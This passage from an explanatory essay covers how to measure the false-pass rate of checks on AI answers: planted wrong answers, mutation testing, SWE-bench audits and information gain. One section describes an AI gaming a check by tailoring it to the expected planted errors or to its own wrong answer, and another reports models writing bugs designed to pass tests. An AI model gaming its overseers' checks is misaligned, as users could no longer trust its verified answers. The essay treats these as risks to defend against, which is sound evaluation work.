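POPPER can reject "no association" without testing whether a gene affects IL-2, as the ZAP70 example shows. The second round of testing found that ZAP70 and the IL-2 pathway genes tend to be active in the same tissues. This would be expected if ZAP70 regulates IL-2. But ZAP70 works mainly in T cells, the immune cells that produce most IL-2, so tissues with many T cells will show high activity for both. Any other gene that is active mainly in T cells would probably pass this test, even if it had no effect on IL-2.

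The fourth round is better evidence because people inherit their gene variants before they develop immune traits. But a gene could affect those traits without changing IL-2 production. Rejecting the null sub-hypothesis in either round shows that some association exists, while concluding that ZAP70 regulates IL-2 also requires ruling out the other explanations that predict the same association.

Nobody measured how often POPPER validates a gene that merely correlates with IL-2. The published error rate of 8.2% applies only to genes with no link to IL-2, because shuffling the columns removes non-causal correlations along with real regulation. If half of the false candidates merely correlate with IL-2 and pass as often as true regulators do (58% of the time), the probability that a validated hypothesis is true drops from 0.75 to 0.43.

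Even shuffled data produced false passes. In one case, the design agent proposed testing whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to IL-2. The execution agent looked only at how strongly variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself, not at any IL-2 trait. It used data from neutrophils, immune cells that may not make IL-2, and turned the effect score into a very small p-value.

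Fa and Culjak note more generally that POPPER has so far only analysed existing data, not run physical experiments. Biologists can test whether a gene regulates IL-2 by changing the gene's activity and measuring IL-2. The screen that supplied Huang and colleagues with their true hypotheses did this in human T cells. It could also have supplied harder false hypotheses, about genes that correlate with IL-2 but do not affect it when their activity is changed.

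## Estimating severity by planting wrong answers

POPPER could report a false-pass rate because it tested hypotheses that had been made false by shuffling the data. Most checks can be measured the same way. Someone collects answers known to be false, puts each one through the check as if it were the AI's answer, and counts how many pass. The share that passes estimates the false-pass rate, and one minus that share estimates severity.

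The method does not require anyone to judge the AI's answer. An engineer may not know why the bank's service is slow today, but will know the cause if a colleague has slowed down a server on purpose. The simplest wrong answer to plant is an empty one, such as an unchanged program offered as a bug fix, which will expose a criterion that any answer would pass. To find subtler weaknesses, the engineer needs wrong answers that look right.

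The engineer also needs to run the check on some true answers. A check that rejects everything catches every planted wrong answer, and only its false-rejection rate shows that it is useless.

### Mutation testing

Software testers have planted errors in programs since the 1970s, a practice called mutation testing. They make copies of a working program, each with one small fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. They then run the same tests on every faulty copy, or mutant. If at least one test fails, the mutant is killed, and otherwise it survives. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) defines the mutation score as the share of mutants that make a test fail.

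Suppose a shop's program gives free delivery on orders of £50 or more. An AI proposes two tests, one checking that the program charges for delivery on a £20 order and the other that it doesn't on an £80 order. The table shows six altered copies of the program.

| Altered rule | Order of £20 | Order of £80 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free only above £50 | Pays | Free | Survives |
| Free from £60 | Pays | Free | Survives |
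| Free up to £50 | Free | Pays | Killed |
| Always free | Free | Free | Killed |
| Never free | Pays | Pays | Killed |
| Not free below £50, otherwise free | Pays | Free | Equivalent |

The last copy has a differently worded rule but gives the same result as the original for every order. It is an equivalent mutant rather than a wrong answer, so no correct test could kill it. Testers have to leave it out of the score, or they would penalize the tests for passing a correct program. The two tests kill three of the five remaining mutants, a score of 60%. A third test, with an order of exactly £50, would kill the two survivors.

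Equivalent mutants are hard to recognise in longer programs, and no general procedure can always decide whether two programs behave alike. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, cite estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent. Overlooking them can greatly inflate the estimated false-pass rate. If tests kill 76 of 100 mutants and 20 of the 24 survivors are equivalent, the false-pass rate is 4 in 80, or 5%, but a tester who counted all the survivors would put it at 24%.

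Equivalent mutants help measure false rejections. If a test fails on a correct program because an error message is worded differently, the test is too strict.

### Why code coverage is not enough

Many programmers judge their tests by coverage, the share of lines the tests run. In the delivery example, the two original tests run every line, so coverage is 100%, but two of the five wrong programs pass both tests. Unlike coverage, the mutation score measures the share of wrong programs the tests detect. Low coverage is still a useful warning, because a test can't detect a fault in a line it never runs.

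Statement coverage and the share of mutants killed can differ widely for tests written by AI. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, had twelve language models write tests for several sets of programs. On TestEval, a set of short programs, the tests covered 92% of the statements on average but killed only 50% of the mutants.

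Planted errors also test the software that runs the tests and reports the result. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of older program-repair systems, one of which let a repaired version of the PHP interpreter help judge its own tests. A deliberately broken interpreter could have revealed this problem, but measuring coverage would not have, since the right lines of code may run even when the reported result is wrong.

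### How many wrong answers to plant

A small number of planted answers gives only a rough estimate. If 3 of 30 pass, the estimated false-pass rate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 27%. Three or more passes would be surprising if the true rate were below 2%, as would three or fewer if it were above 27%.

| Planted answers that pass | Estimated false-pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
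| 0 of 30 | 0% | 0% to 9.5% |
| 3 of 30 | 10% | 2% to 27% |
| 0 of 300 | 0% | 0% to 1% |
| 30 of 300 | 10% | 7% to 14% |

The intervals for zero passes give only an upper limit. If the true pass rate were 9.5%, there would be a 5% chance that all 30 planted answers failed (0.905 to the power of 30), so zero passes out of 30 cannot rule out a rate just under 10%. If none of *n* planted answers pass, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. More exactly, it takes 59 planted answers with no passes to show that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

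Uncertainty in the false-pass rate affects how far a user can rely on a pass. If an answer has a prior probability of 0.3 of being true and true answers pass 95% of the time, a false-pass rate of 10% gives a passing answer a 0.80 probability of being true. That probability is 0.95 at the low end of the interval for 3 false passes in 30 planted wrong answers, and 0.61 at the high end.

These intervals assume that each planted answer is an independent draw from the errors that matter. Thirty planted answers that are all variations on three mistakes are closer to three independent draws than to thirty. With three draws and no passes, the upper limit is 63%.

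### Planting errors in experiments and data

The method works for any check that someone can run on a case with a known answer. Experimenters had injected the faults in the banking data, so the engineer could count how often the monitoring software marked Tomcat01's memory when the fault was somewhere else.

Suppose an AI says that a river contains a certain pesticide and proposes a chemical test to confirm it. A laboratory can plant wrong answers by running the test on blanks, which contain none of the pesticide. It also runs the test on spiked samples, to which someone has added a known amount. A positive result from a blank is a false pass, and a negative result from a spiked sample is a false rejection.

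Blanks of pure water would show whether the equipment is contaminated, but the AI is more likely to be wrong because another chemical in the river gives the same signal. Water from upstream of the farms would be a better blank, and upstream water with a related pesticide added would be better still.

In data analysis, a shuffled dataset serves as the blank, as in the POPPER study. Any effect the analysis finds there is false. The analyst has to repeat the whole analysis on each shuffled copy, including the choice of method. Rerunning only the final formula would omit any selection that led to it and make the false-pass rate look too low.

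Sometimes the checker can keep the real data and replace the prediction, which requires no new measurement. Suppose the engineers testing the AI's claim that a filter removes 40% of a pollutant measure 42%, and accept any measurement within 20 points of the prediction. They can replace the AI's prediction with the other multiples of 5 from 0% to 100%. Seven of these 20 wrong predictions would pass, including 25% and 60%. With a tolerance of 2 points, none would pass.

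The A-Lab team could have done something similar by calculating the diffraction patterns of known disordered compounds and giving them to its identification software. Each match to a new ordered compound would have been a false pass. This test would have measured the error that A-Lab's critics later described.

### How many wrong patches passed SWE-bench

Researchers have used related methods on SWE-bench, a benchmark that the AI industry relied on for years. It is built from problems that users reported in 12 Python projects. An AI receives a problem description and the project's code, and writes a patch, a change to the code meant to fix the problem. The benchmark counts the problem as solved if certain tests from the project pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks, selected after hired developers screened out tasks with unsuitable tests.

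In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches from three AI tools that had passed SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

The researchers then built a tool called PatchDiff, which asks a language model to write a test that the AI's patch and the developers' fix do not both pass. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches it flagged. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not judge the other 51 because the problem descriptions did not say what the program should do in the disputed cases.

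Combining these results, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong and that the tools' scores were 6.4 percentage points too high on average (6.2 in the abstract). They counted none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31% instead of 11.0%. Patches that were wrong in ways PatchDiff did not find would raise either figure.

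The 11% is the share of passing patches that are wrong, not the false-pass rate, which is the share of wrong patches that pass. The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of the false-pass rate. Of the three tools' 1,500 attempts, 877 passed and 623 failed. About 97 of the passing patches were wrong. If all the failed attempts were wrong too, the tests passed 97 of 720 wrong attempts, or 13%. Counting all the undecided patches as wrong would raise the rate to about 30%.

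In a later study, *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) planted errors to find gaps in a benchmark's tests. They first had a language model write tests for code that each patch affected but the existing tests did not run. Then they had a model write mutants of the developers' fix that passed the benchmark's tests. Three language models voted on whether each mutant was wrong, and if a wrong mutant also passed the new tests, they added a test to reject it.

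In one task, the program had to pass a database password to another program as text. The benchmark's test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed it without converting the password. Those patches failed a new test that used a number as the password.

Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard that had passed the original tests. The best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. An earlier project had strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 tasks, so a failure to find gaps in a check may mean that the search was weak.

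The researchers also strengthened a similar share of tasks in a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, where the best agent scored only 45.9%, so even a difficult benchmark can lack severe tests.

The paper calls all the rejected patches incorrect, which is probably too strong. The new tests take their expected results from the developers' fix, and a patch can differ from that fix in ways the problem description allows. The researchers used language models to find and loosen tests tied to details of the fix, but language models can miss some. Wu and colleagues note that additional tests can expose missed faults but also reject valid alternatives. They decline to combine such rates into one figure because the studies start from different sets of patches. Still, 19.8% is within the earlier study's range of 11% to 31%, so the two results are at least consistent.

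### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

The main objection to planting wrong answers is that an AI's real errors may differ from the planted ones. A tool that changes one symbol at a time produces many programs that fail almost any test. If real mistakes are subtler, the planted ones will make the check look more severe than it is.

Sorting the planted errors by kind improves the estimate if someone knows roughly how common each kind is among the AI's real mistakes. Suppose 20 of 30 planted answers contain arithmetic slips, none of which pass the check, and 10 contain misread instructions, 3 of which pass. Overall, 10% of the planted answers pass. But if four fifths of the AI's real mistakes are misreadings and the rest are arithmetic slips, the estimated pass rate for real mistakes is 24% (0.8 × 30%). This estimate leaves out any kind of mistake that nobody thought to plant.

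Researchers also compare mutants with real bugs directly. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) uses two measures. The first is whether the tests that expose a real bug also kill the mutants. The second is the share of mutants that are coupled to real bugs, which roughly means that the same tests catch both. The Ochiai coefficient measures this overlap as the number of tests that fail on both the mutant and the bug, divided by the square root of the number that fail on the mutant times the number that fail on the bug. If 4 tests fail on the bug, 9 fail on the mutant, and 3 fail on both, the coefficient is 3 / √(4 × 9), or 0.5.

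Mutants written by language models seem to do better on such measures than those produced by fixed rules. *Test vs Mutant* cites evidence that the model-written ones often make the same tests fail as the real faults do. But even a mutant that behaves like a human programmer's bug may not behave like an AI's bug.

#### Mutation scores and real bugs

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, tested whether test suites with higher mutation scores find more real bugs. They had eleven language models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods that had each once contained a bug. Some models ran both with and without reasoning, making 13 versions in all. A bug counted as detected if at least one test passed on the fixed method and failed on the buggy one.

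For tests written from the fixed code, the versions with higher mutation scores also detected more bugs (r = 0.86), but the correlation was weak within the tests of a single model. A mutation score could therefore help someone choose between models, but it was a poor guide to which of one model's test sets would find more bugs. Branch coverage, the share of the program's decision outcomes that the tests exercise, did as well as the mutation score for comparing models.

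Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for tests written from buggy code, because mutation testing requires tests that pass on the starting program. It would discard any test that exposed the original bug.

This limitation is serious when checking an AI's answer, because the answer itself may be wrong. The AI's test of the shop's returns program would catch mutants that count 29 or 31 working days, for a mutation score of 100%, but it would still pass the AI's own mistake of counting working days at all. The errors have to be planted in something known to be correct, such as a reference program or the owner's own list of dates.

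#### Faults that AI models make

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs in large language models generated code?*, used real AI mistakes. Five language models wrote 233,300 programs from task descriptions, half of which were deliberately unclear. Of these programs, 73,785 were faulty. The researchers kept only faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests could trigger, and then only the hardest of those for each model and task, which left 6,066.

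They distinguished triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if it gives the program an input that produces a wrong output. It detects the fault only if it also rejects that output.

The researchers repeatedly picked tests from an AI-written collection until the selected tests reached the highest mutation score possible with that collection. These tests triggered 32% of the hard faults but detected only 1% to 2%. Tests selected for branch coverage triggered 39% and detected about as few. One reason is that the language model was given the faulty program when it wrote the tests. When the researchers hid the program and had the expected results rewritten from the task description, detection by the tests selected for mutation score rose by about 7 percentage points on average. In the best case it rose from 1% to 29%.

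Hamidi and colleagues conclude that planted faults do not resemble the faults that language models make. Their evidence is indirect, inferred mainly from how few faults the selected tests triggered. They had chosen those faults for being hard to trigger, and had excluded 43,272 easier ones, 59% of the total, that ordinary testing would probably catch. The study does show that a high mutation score does not rule out the mistakes that remain after the easy ones are gone. Those are the ones a user should worry about, because the AI has probably fixed the easy ones before presenting its answer.

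#### Mutants written to slip past the tests

Kiele and colleagues planted the opposite kind of error, aimed at the gaps in a particular set of tests. They gave a language model a programming problem, a correct solution and the existing tests, and asked it for one subtle bug that would pass them all. For comparison, they also had the model write bugs without seeing the tests. They also used mutmut, a tool that changes code by fixed rules.

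The problems came from two benchmarks: HumanEval, which has about 8 tests per problem, and MBPP, which has 3. Each problem also has a much larger set of tests, which the researchers used to confirm that a surviving program was wrong. The table is calculated from their counts for the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It leaves out programs that did not run and those that passed both sets of tests.

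| Source of the planted errors | HumanEval: wrong programs that passed the existing tests | MBPP: wrong programs that passed the existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 126 of 1,599 (8%) | 195 of 1,714 (11%) |
| Model that did not see the tests | 20 of 163 (12%) | 87 of 348 (25%) |
| Model that saw the tests | 144 of 148 (97%) | 299 of 301 (99%) |

The tests were the same in every row, yet their apparent false-pass rate on HumanEval ranges from 8% to 97%, so a false-pass rate means little unless the kind of wrong answer is specified. The low rates are for mistakes made without regard to the tests, while the high rates are for mistakes designed to pass them and are close to the worst case.

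An AI that writes a program without seeing the tests is probably closer to the second row than the third. If it sees the tests and keeps revising until they pass, it moves towards the third row, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A user who knows only the 8% figure would then greatly overrate the check.

The larger sets of tests also missed faults. Kiele and colleagues read all 65 programs that Gemini had written after seeing the tests and that had passed both sets. Only 9 were equivalent to the correct solution, and 49 contained real faults. For the other 7, the task description was too vague to tell whether the program was correct.

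### When the AI knows which errors to expect

An AI that proposes a check may know which wrong answers people will plant to test the check. In the extreme case, it could propose a check that rejects only the 30 planted answers. None of them would pass, so the interval for the false-pass rate would lie below 10%, even though every other wrong answer would pass. A milder version is more likely. If the AI knows that the planted programs for the shop will count one day too many or too few, it can write a test that catches exactly those errors and leave out orders that arrive in two parcels.

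People can prevent this by choosing the planted answers independently, after the check is fixed:

1. The AI submits the check and its pass criterion, and nobody changes either afterwards.
2. Someone else draws wrong answers at random from a large pool that the AI has not seen, and adds some true answers.
3. Whoever runs the check does not know which answers are planted.
4. The report gives every pass and failure, sorted by the kind of mistake.

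If the AI revises the check after seeing the results, it needs a new set of planted answers. Suppose it submits 20 different checks, each with a false-pass rate of 20%, and we test them all on the same 10 planted answers. The chance that at least one check rejects all 10 is 90%, and that check will look severe. With 30 planted answers the chance is about 2%, if the AI learns nothing from its failures. If it learns which planted answers passed, it can revise the check to reject those without making it better at rejecting other wrong answers.

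Planted answers may not be fully independent even if they are kept secret. Wu and colleagues point out that withholding tests until the AI has chosen its patch separates the tests from the patch in procedure, but that tests written by the same model may still share its interpretation of the task. A hidden test may also have been in the model's training data. Likewise, if the model that misread "30 days" also writes the wrong answers, it may never plant working days as a mistake.

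Choosing the errors late also doesn't stop the AI from choosing a check that suits its own answer. Suppose it has ten checks, and each independently passes 10% of wrong answers. A wrong answer then has a 65% chance of passing at least one of them. If the AI proposes a check that its wrong answer passes, independent planting will correctly estimate the check's false-pass rate at 10%, but that rate is misleading for this answer. The user can avoid this by having someone else choose the check, or by requiring the AI to propose it before working out its answer.

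Deliberately trying to fool the check is useful, even though it cannot give a realistic error rate. A second AI can study the fixed check and try to write a wrong answer that passes, as Gemini did for nearly every HumanEval problem. Each success identifies a case that the check does not cover, such as an order of exactly £50. The user can then see how the first AI's answer handles that case and compare it with what the shop wants.

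## Calculating how strict a test must be before accepting it

An estimate of a check's false-pass rate is useful only if the user knows how low the rate has to be. The required rate depends on how likely the answer was to be true before the check and how sure the user wants to be after a pass.

The formula in the first section gives the probability that an answer is true after a pass as *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*), where *p* is the prior probability, *a* the true-pass rate and *b* the false-pass rate. If the user wants this probability to be at least *t*, solving for *b* gives the highest false-pass rate they can allow:

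*b* ≤ *pa*(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − *p*))

With a prior of 0.3, a true-pass rate of 90% and a target confidence of 95%, the limit on the false-pass rate is 0.0135 / 0.665, or about 2%. The table gives the limit for other cases with the same true-pass rate. The number in brackets is how many independent planted wrong answers the check must reject, without passing any, to show at the 95% confidence level that its false-pass rate is below the limit.

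| Prior probability | Wanted confidence 80% | Wanted confidence 95% | Wanted confidence 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% (119) | 0.53% (568) | 0.10% (2,965) |
| 0.3 | 9.6% (30) | 2.0% (147) | 0.39% (768) |
| 0.5 | 22.5% (12) | 4.7% (62) | 0.91% (329) |

A user who wants to be 95% sure of an answer with a prior of 0.3 needs to see the check reject about 150 planted wrong answers, and if one of them passes, the number rises to 232. That is a lot of work for one answer, but a user who runs many similar answers through the same check needs to do it only once.

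A less demanding user can average over the plausible false-pass rates instead of requiring near certainty that the rate is below the limit. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand and none of 48 planted answers passes, the average falls to 2%. There is still a 37% chance that the real rate is above the limit, but it may also be far below it.

The required confidence can be calculated from how bad each of the two errors is. If accepting a false answer is 19 times as bad as rejecting a true one, accepting is worthwhile once the answer is 95% likely to be true, since 19 / (19 + 1) = 0.95. The user in the persuasion model, who accepted answers at 50%, treated both errors as equally bad.

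The same requirement can be stated as a likelihood ratio. A prior of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7, and a confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. To raise the odds that much, a pass must be about 44 times as probable if the answer is true as if it is false.

### When the rivals can be modelled

Sometimes the user can calculate the false-pass rate without planting anything. For the program that crashes in one run out of ten, the rate depends only on the number of clean runs. If the prior is 0.3, the user needs 36 clean runs for 95% confidence.

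Suppose an AI answers that a new filter removes 40% of a pollutant, and the rival answer is that it removes 30%, like the old filter. Each reading has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The engineers average three readings and accept the AI's answer if the average is above 36.3%. A true answer would pass this cut-off 90% of the time.

A check's power against a rival answer is the chance that it rejects the AI's answer when the rival is true, or one minus the false-pass rate. Against a filter that removes 30%, the power is 98.5%. Against one that removes 35%, it is only 67%, and the engineers would need 12 readings and a higher cut-off to raise it to 98.5%. Halving the distance between two answers quadruples the number of readings needed. Glymour notes that power against any fixed alternative approaches 1 as the sample grows, but slowly if the alternative is close. The engineers therefore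 have to decide how close a rival they want the check to detect.

Three readings are 62 times as likely to pass the test if the filter removes 40%, as the AI says, than if it removes 30%. This exceeds the required ratio of 44. But the 62 covers all passing results together, and the engineers will also know the average of the readings. An average of 36.5 passes but is only 6 times as probable if the AI's answer is true, which raises the probability of that answer from 0.3 to just 0.72. An average of 40 would be about 400 times as probable.

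The engineers can allow for this by calculating, before they measure, how likely the result is to reach a ratio of 44. Statisticians call this Bayes factor design analysis. With three readings, a filter that removes 40% has a 74% chance of reaching that ratio. With five, the chance is 92%, and a filter that removes 30% reaches it only 0.1% of the time. So the engineers should plan five readings and accept the answer if the average is at least 36.9%. If either answer predicted a range of values, they could simulate many trials with values drawn from that range and count how often the ratio reached 44.

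### Expected information gain

Power and likelihood ratios measure what a particular check can do. To choose between several checks, statisticians often use expected information gain, the average amount by which a check's result would reduce uncertainty. Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956, according to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026).

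The information gained from a check is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty, measured in bits. If an answer has probability *q* of being true, the uncertainty about it is −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*), which is 1 bit when *q* is 0.5 and 0 when *q* is 0 or 1. Suppose an answer and its only rival are equally likely, and a check passes the answer 95% of the time and the rival 5% of the time. Whether the check passes or fails, one of the two ends up with a probability of 0.95. That leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, a gain of 0.71 bits. If the check passes the rival 90% of the time instead, a pass raises the answer's probability only from 0.50 to 0.51. A fail lowers it to 0.33, but fails are rare, so the expected gain is only 0.007 bits. Matching the better check would take roughly 210 of these, each independent of the others, rather than the 100 or so that dividing 0.71 by 0.007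 gives, because each check leaves less uncertainty for the next to remove.

| Passes the answer | Passes the rival | Probability of the answer after a pass | Probability after a fail | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.007 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

The last two rows have the same expected gain, but only the check that passes half of the true answers and 1% of the false ones can justify accepting an answer. The other check, which passes nearly every true answer and half of the false ones, is good for ruling out wrong answers. Information gain can therefore help a user decide which check to run first, but they still need the threshold to decide whether a pass is enough to accept the answer.

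### How informative AI-proposed experiments are

Researchers have started to use this measure on the experiments that AI systems choose. For *BoxingGym*, Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) built ten simulated worlds, such as one where the AI has to find hidden sources of a signal by measuring its strength at different points. They compared the expected gain of each experiment an AI chose with that of the best of 100 random ones. GPT-4o had the smallest shortfall of the six language models, but the researchers conclude that all six struggled. Telling the models what the world represented did not generally help, partly because the models made strong assumptions and did not drop them. The measure is reliable here because the researchers wrote the worlds, but in a real laboratory its reliability would depend on whether the assumed model of the outcomes was right.

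Newer models still choose far less informative experiments than those picked by calculation. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), the AI has to judge a biological hypothesis, for example that a drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. It can look up the results of 16 related published experiments, one at a time. The table shows how much the first experiment reduced uncertainty on average.

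| How the first experiment was chosen | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.023 |
| By a language model, best case | 0.062 |
| By calculated expected gain, using outcomes from past experiments | 0.131 |
| By calculated expected gain, using simulated outcomes | 0.155 |

The models that chose experiments themselves included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For the calculation, the researchers trained a language model to give accurate probabilities, asked it how each possible result would change its belief, and picked the experiment with the largest expected effect on that belief. The trained model did no better than the others when the researchers asked it to choose.

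The advantage is probably smaller than the table suggests. The researchers measured information by the beliefs of a model from the same family as the one used in the calculation, which favours their method. The calculation only slightly beat Claude Opus 5 on the other measure, how quickly belief in the correct conclusion grew. All the gains are small compared with 0.71 bits because the experiments concerned other drugs, genes or cells and bore only indirectly on the hypothesis.

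In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) study a problem closer to the engineer's at the bank. They simulated 60 networks of 20 invented genes, gave each network one hidden fault, and asked seven language models to find it by experiment. In 43 networks, another fault would have produced the same initial symptoms, but an available experiment could distinguish the two. In those networks, 24.1% of the experiments the models ran could distinguish the two faults, compared with 19.2% of randomly chosen experiments.

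The models ran at least one such experiment anyway in 91% of sessions, but they named the right fault in only 30% of those. To find out why, the researchers gave the models a finished log of experiments. When the log also listed what each of two competing faults predicted for every experiment, the models identified the right fault 88% to 100% of the time, compared with 51% to 74% when they had to work out the predictions themselves. When the results favoured neither fault, the models said so in only 30% to 53% of cases, and otherwise usually chose the fault whose prediction was slightly closer.

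So an AI can judge a check reasonably well once someone has set out what each rival hypothesis predicts, but it can be unreliable at working out those predictions itself. Some newer systems divide the work accordingly. In *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), a language model proposes candidate models of a system, such as equations for the speed of a chemical reaction. Ordinary numerical methods then fit the candidates to the data and choose the experiment on which the candidates disagree most. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) describes a similar system, which also favors experiments that help estimate the constants in each model precisely.

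### Combining checks

If no single check is strict enough, a user can require an answer to pass two. Two checks that each have a false-pass rate of 10% will together pass 1% of false answers, but only if their false passes are independent. In general, the combined rate is the first check's rate times the share of its false passes that the second check also passes. The table assumes that the prior is 0.3 and that true answers pass each check 95% of the time, independently of the other check.

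| Share of the first check's false passes that also pass the second | False answers that pass both | Probability that the answer is true after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.89 |
| 80% | 8% | 0.83 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.79 |

An answer that passes one check has a 0.80 probability of being true. A second check that accepts the same false answers lowers that probability slightly, because it also rejects some true answers that passed the first.

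Two checks with the same blind spot, such as two tests that both count working days, tend to pass the same false answers. To measure the overlap, the user can run both checks on the same planted wrong answers and count how many pass both. Multiplying their separately measured pass rates would assume that the checks are independent, which is the point in question. The planted answers that pass the first check also help show what the second should look for.

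Statistical methods for combining results also make assumptions about dependence. Huang and colleagues, who built the POPPER system, point out that Fisher's method of combining p-values requires the p-values to be independent and is not valid if testers stop whenever they like. E-values can be multiplied under a weaker condition, that each one averages at most 1 given the earlier results. But two tests of the same data often violate even that condition. If both give an e-value of 20, the tester can't multiply them to claim 400, but can use their average, 20, which is valid however the two depend on each other.

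### Checks that reject true answers

Each added requirement also rejects more true answers. If ten checks each pass 95% of true answers, independently, only 60% of true answers pass all ten. A lower true-pass rate means the false-pass rate must also be lower before a pass justifies accepting the answer, and it makes a fail weaker evidence that the answer is false. With a prior of 0.3 and a false-pass rate of 2%, a fail lowers the probability that the answer is true to 0.04 if the true-pass rate is 90%, but only to 0.18 if it is 50%.

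The tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes, passed many wrong patches and also rejected many correct ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of these tasks had flaws in the tests or the description that made the task extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

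| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require details of the developers' own fix | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one task, users wanted a diagram tool to show the declared types of variables. The developers' fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load a function of that name. A correct fix that lacks a function of that name fails before the tests check its behavior.

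The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and the audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's tasks. Because the figure is a share of tasks, it does not measure how often the tests reject a correct patch. But it means that a model's failures on the hardest tasks were weak evidence against the model.

A pass on an overly strict test is also partly evidence of memory, because a model that has seen the developers' fix is much more likely to pass than one that solves the problem independently. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a particular new parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended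 SWE-Bench Pro instead. It has since run a similar audit on SWE-Bench Pro, after pass rates on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Designers can test whether a check rejects correct answers by planting some, just as they plant false answers to look for false passes. For a bug fix, several programmers could each write a correct fix without seeing the developers' version. If the tests reject any of these fixes, the tests are too narrow.

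### An acceptance procedure

An engineer at the bank wants to be 95% sure before acting on the AI's answer that Tomcat01 has too little memory. The AI proposes to add memory and see whether the service recovers. The engineer does the following before touching the server:

1. Write down the answer, its prior probability and the wanted confidence. Here they are 0.3 and 95%.
2. List the rivals and their probabilities. Tomcat01 may have a failing disk (0.2), IG02 may be at fault (0.3), or the cause may be in some other component (0.2).
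3. Write down what each rival predicts for the proposed check.
4. Fix the pass criterion. The service must return to its normal response time within ten minutes of the change and stay there for an hour.
5. Estimate how often each rival would pass, by causing each fault on purpose in a copy of the system.
6. Calculate the false-pass rate and compare it with the limit. If it is too high, change the check and repeat from step 3.
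7. Run the check once and report the result, whatever it is.

Step 3 exposes a weakness in this check. A failing disk slows a server by making it wait for data. Adding memory lets the server hold more of the data and use the disk less, so the service may recover even though the diagnosis is wrong. Gogleva and colleagues observed the same thing in their gene networks. On the 20 networks of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 always found a change that restored normal behaviour, but identified the fault only 55% of the time.

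The engineer has tried a second check, a speed test of Tomcat01's disk, which passes if the disk is normal. Suppose the staged faults give the following pass rates.

| Cause | Prior | Recovers with more memory | Disk speed normal | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomcat01 has too little memory | 0.3 | 90% | 97% | 87.3% |
| Tomcat01 has a failing disk | 0.2 | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| IG02 is at fault | 0.3 | 2% | 97% | 1.9% |
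| Another component is at fault | 0.2 | 2% | 97% | 1.9% |

The memory check alone has a false-pass rate of 4.3%, the average over the rivals weighted by their priors. This exceeds the 2.0% limit, and a pass would give the answer a probability of only 0.90. The engineer therefore knows before running the AI's proposed check that it isn't strict enough. With both checks, the false-pass rate is 1.5%, below the limit, which is still about 2.0%. The answer's probability is 0.96 if it passes both checks and 0.05 if it fails either.

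The disk test is a poor check by itself because it passes nearly every wrong answer. It works here because the one it rules out is the main rival that passes the memory check.

The engineer could also have removed the added memory to see whether the slowdown returned. In the study by Gogleva and colleagues, models that changed the faulty gene in both directions named the right fault 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that changed it in one direction, though models that already suspected the right gene may have tested it more thoroughly. At the bank, removing the memory would reveal a coincidental recovery, but it would not distinguish between the two main rival explanations, because a server with a failing disk would also slow down again.

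### When the priors and rivals are guesses

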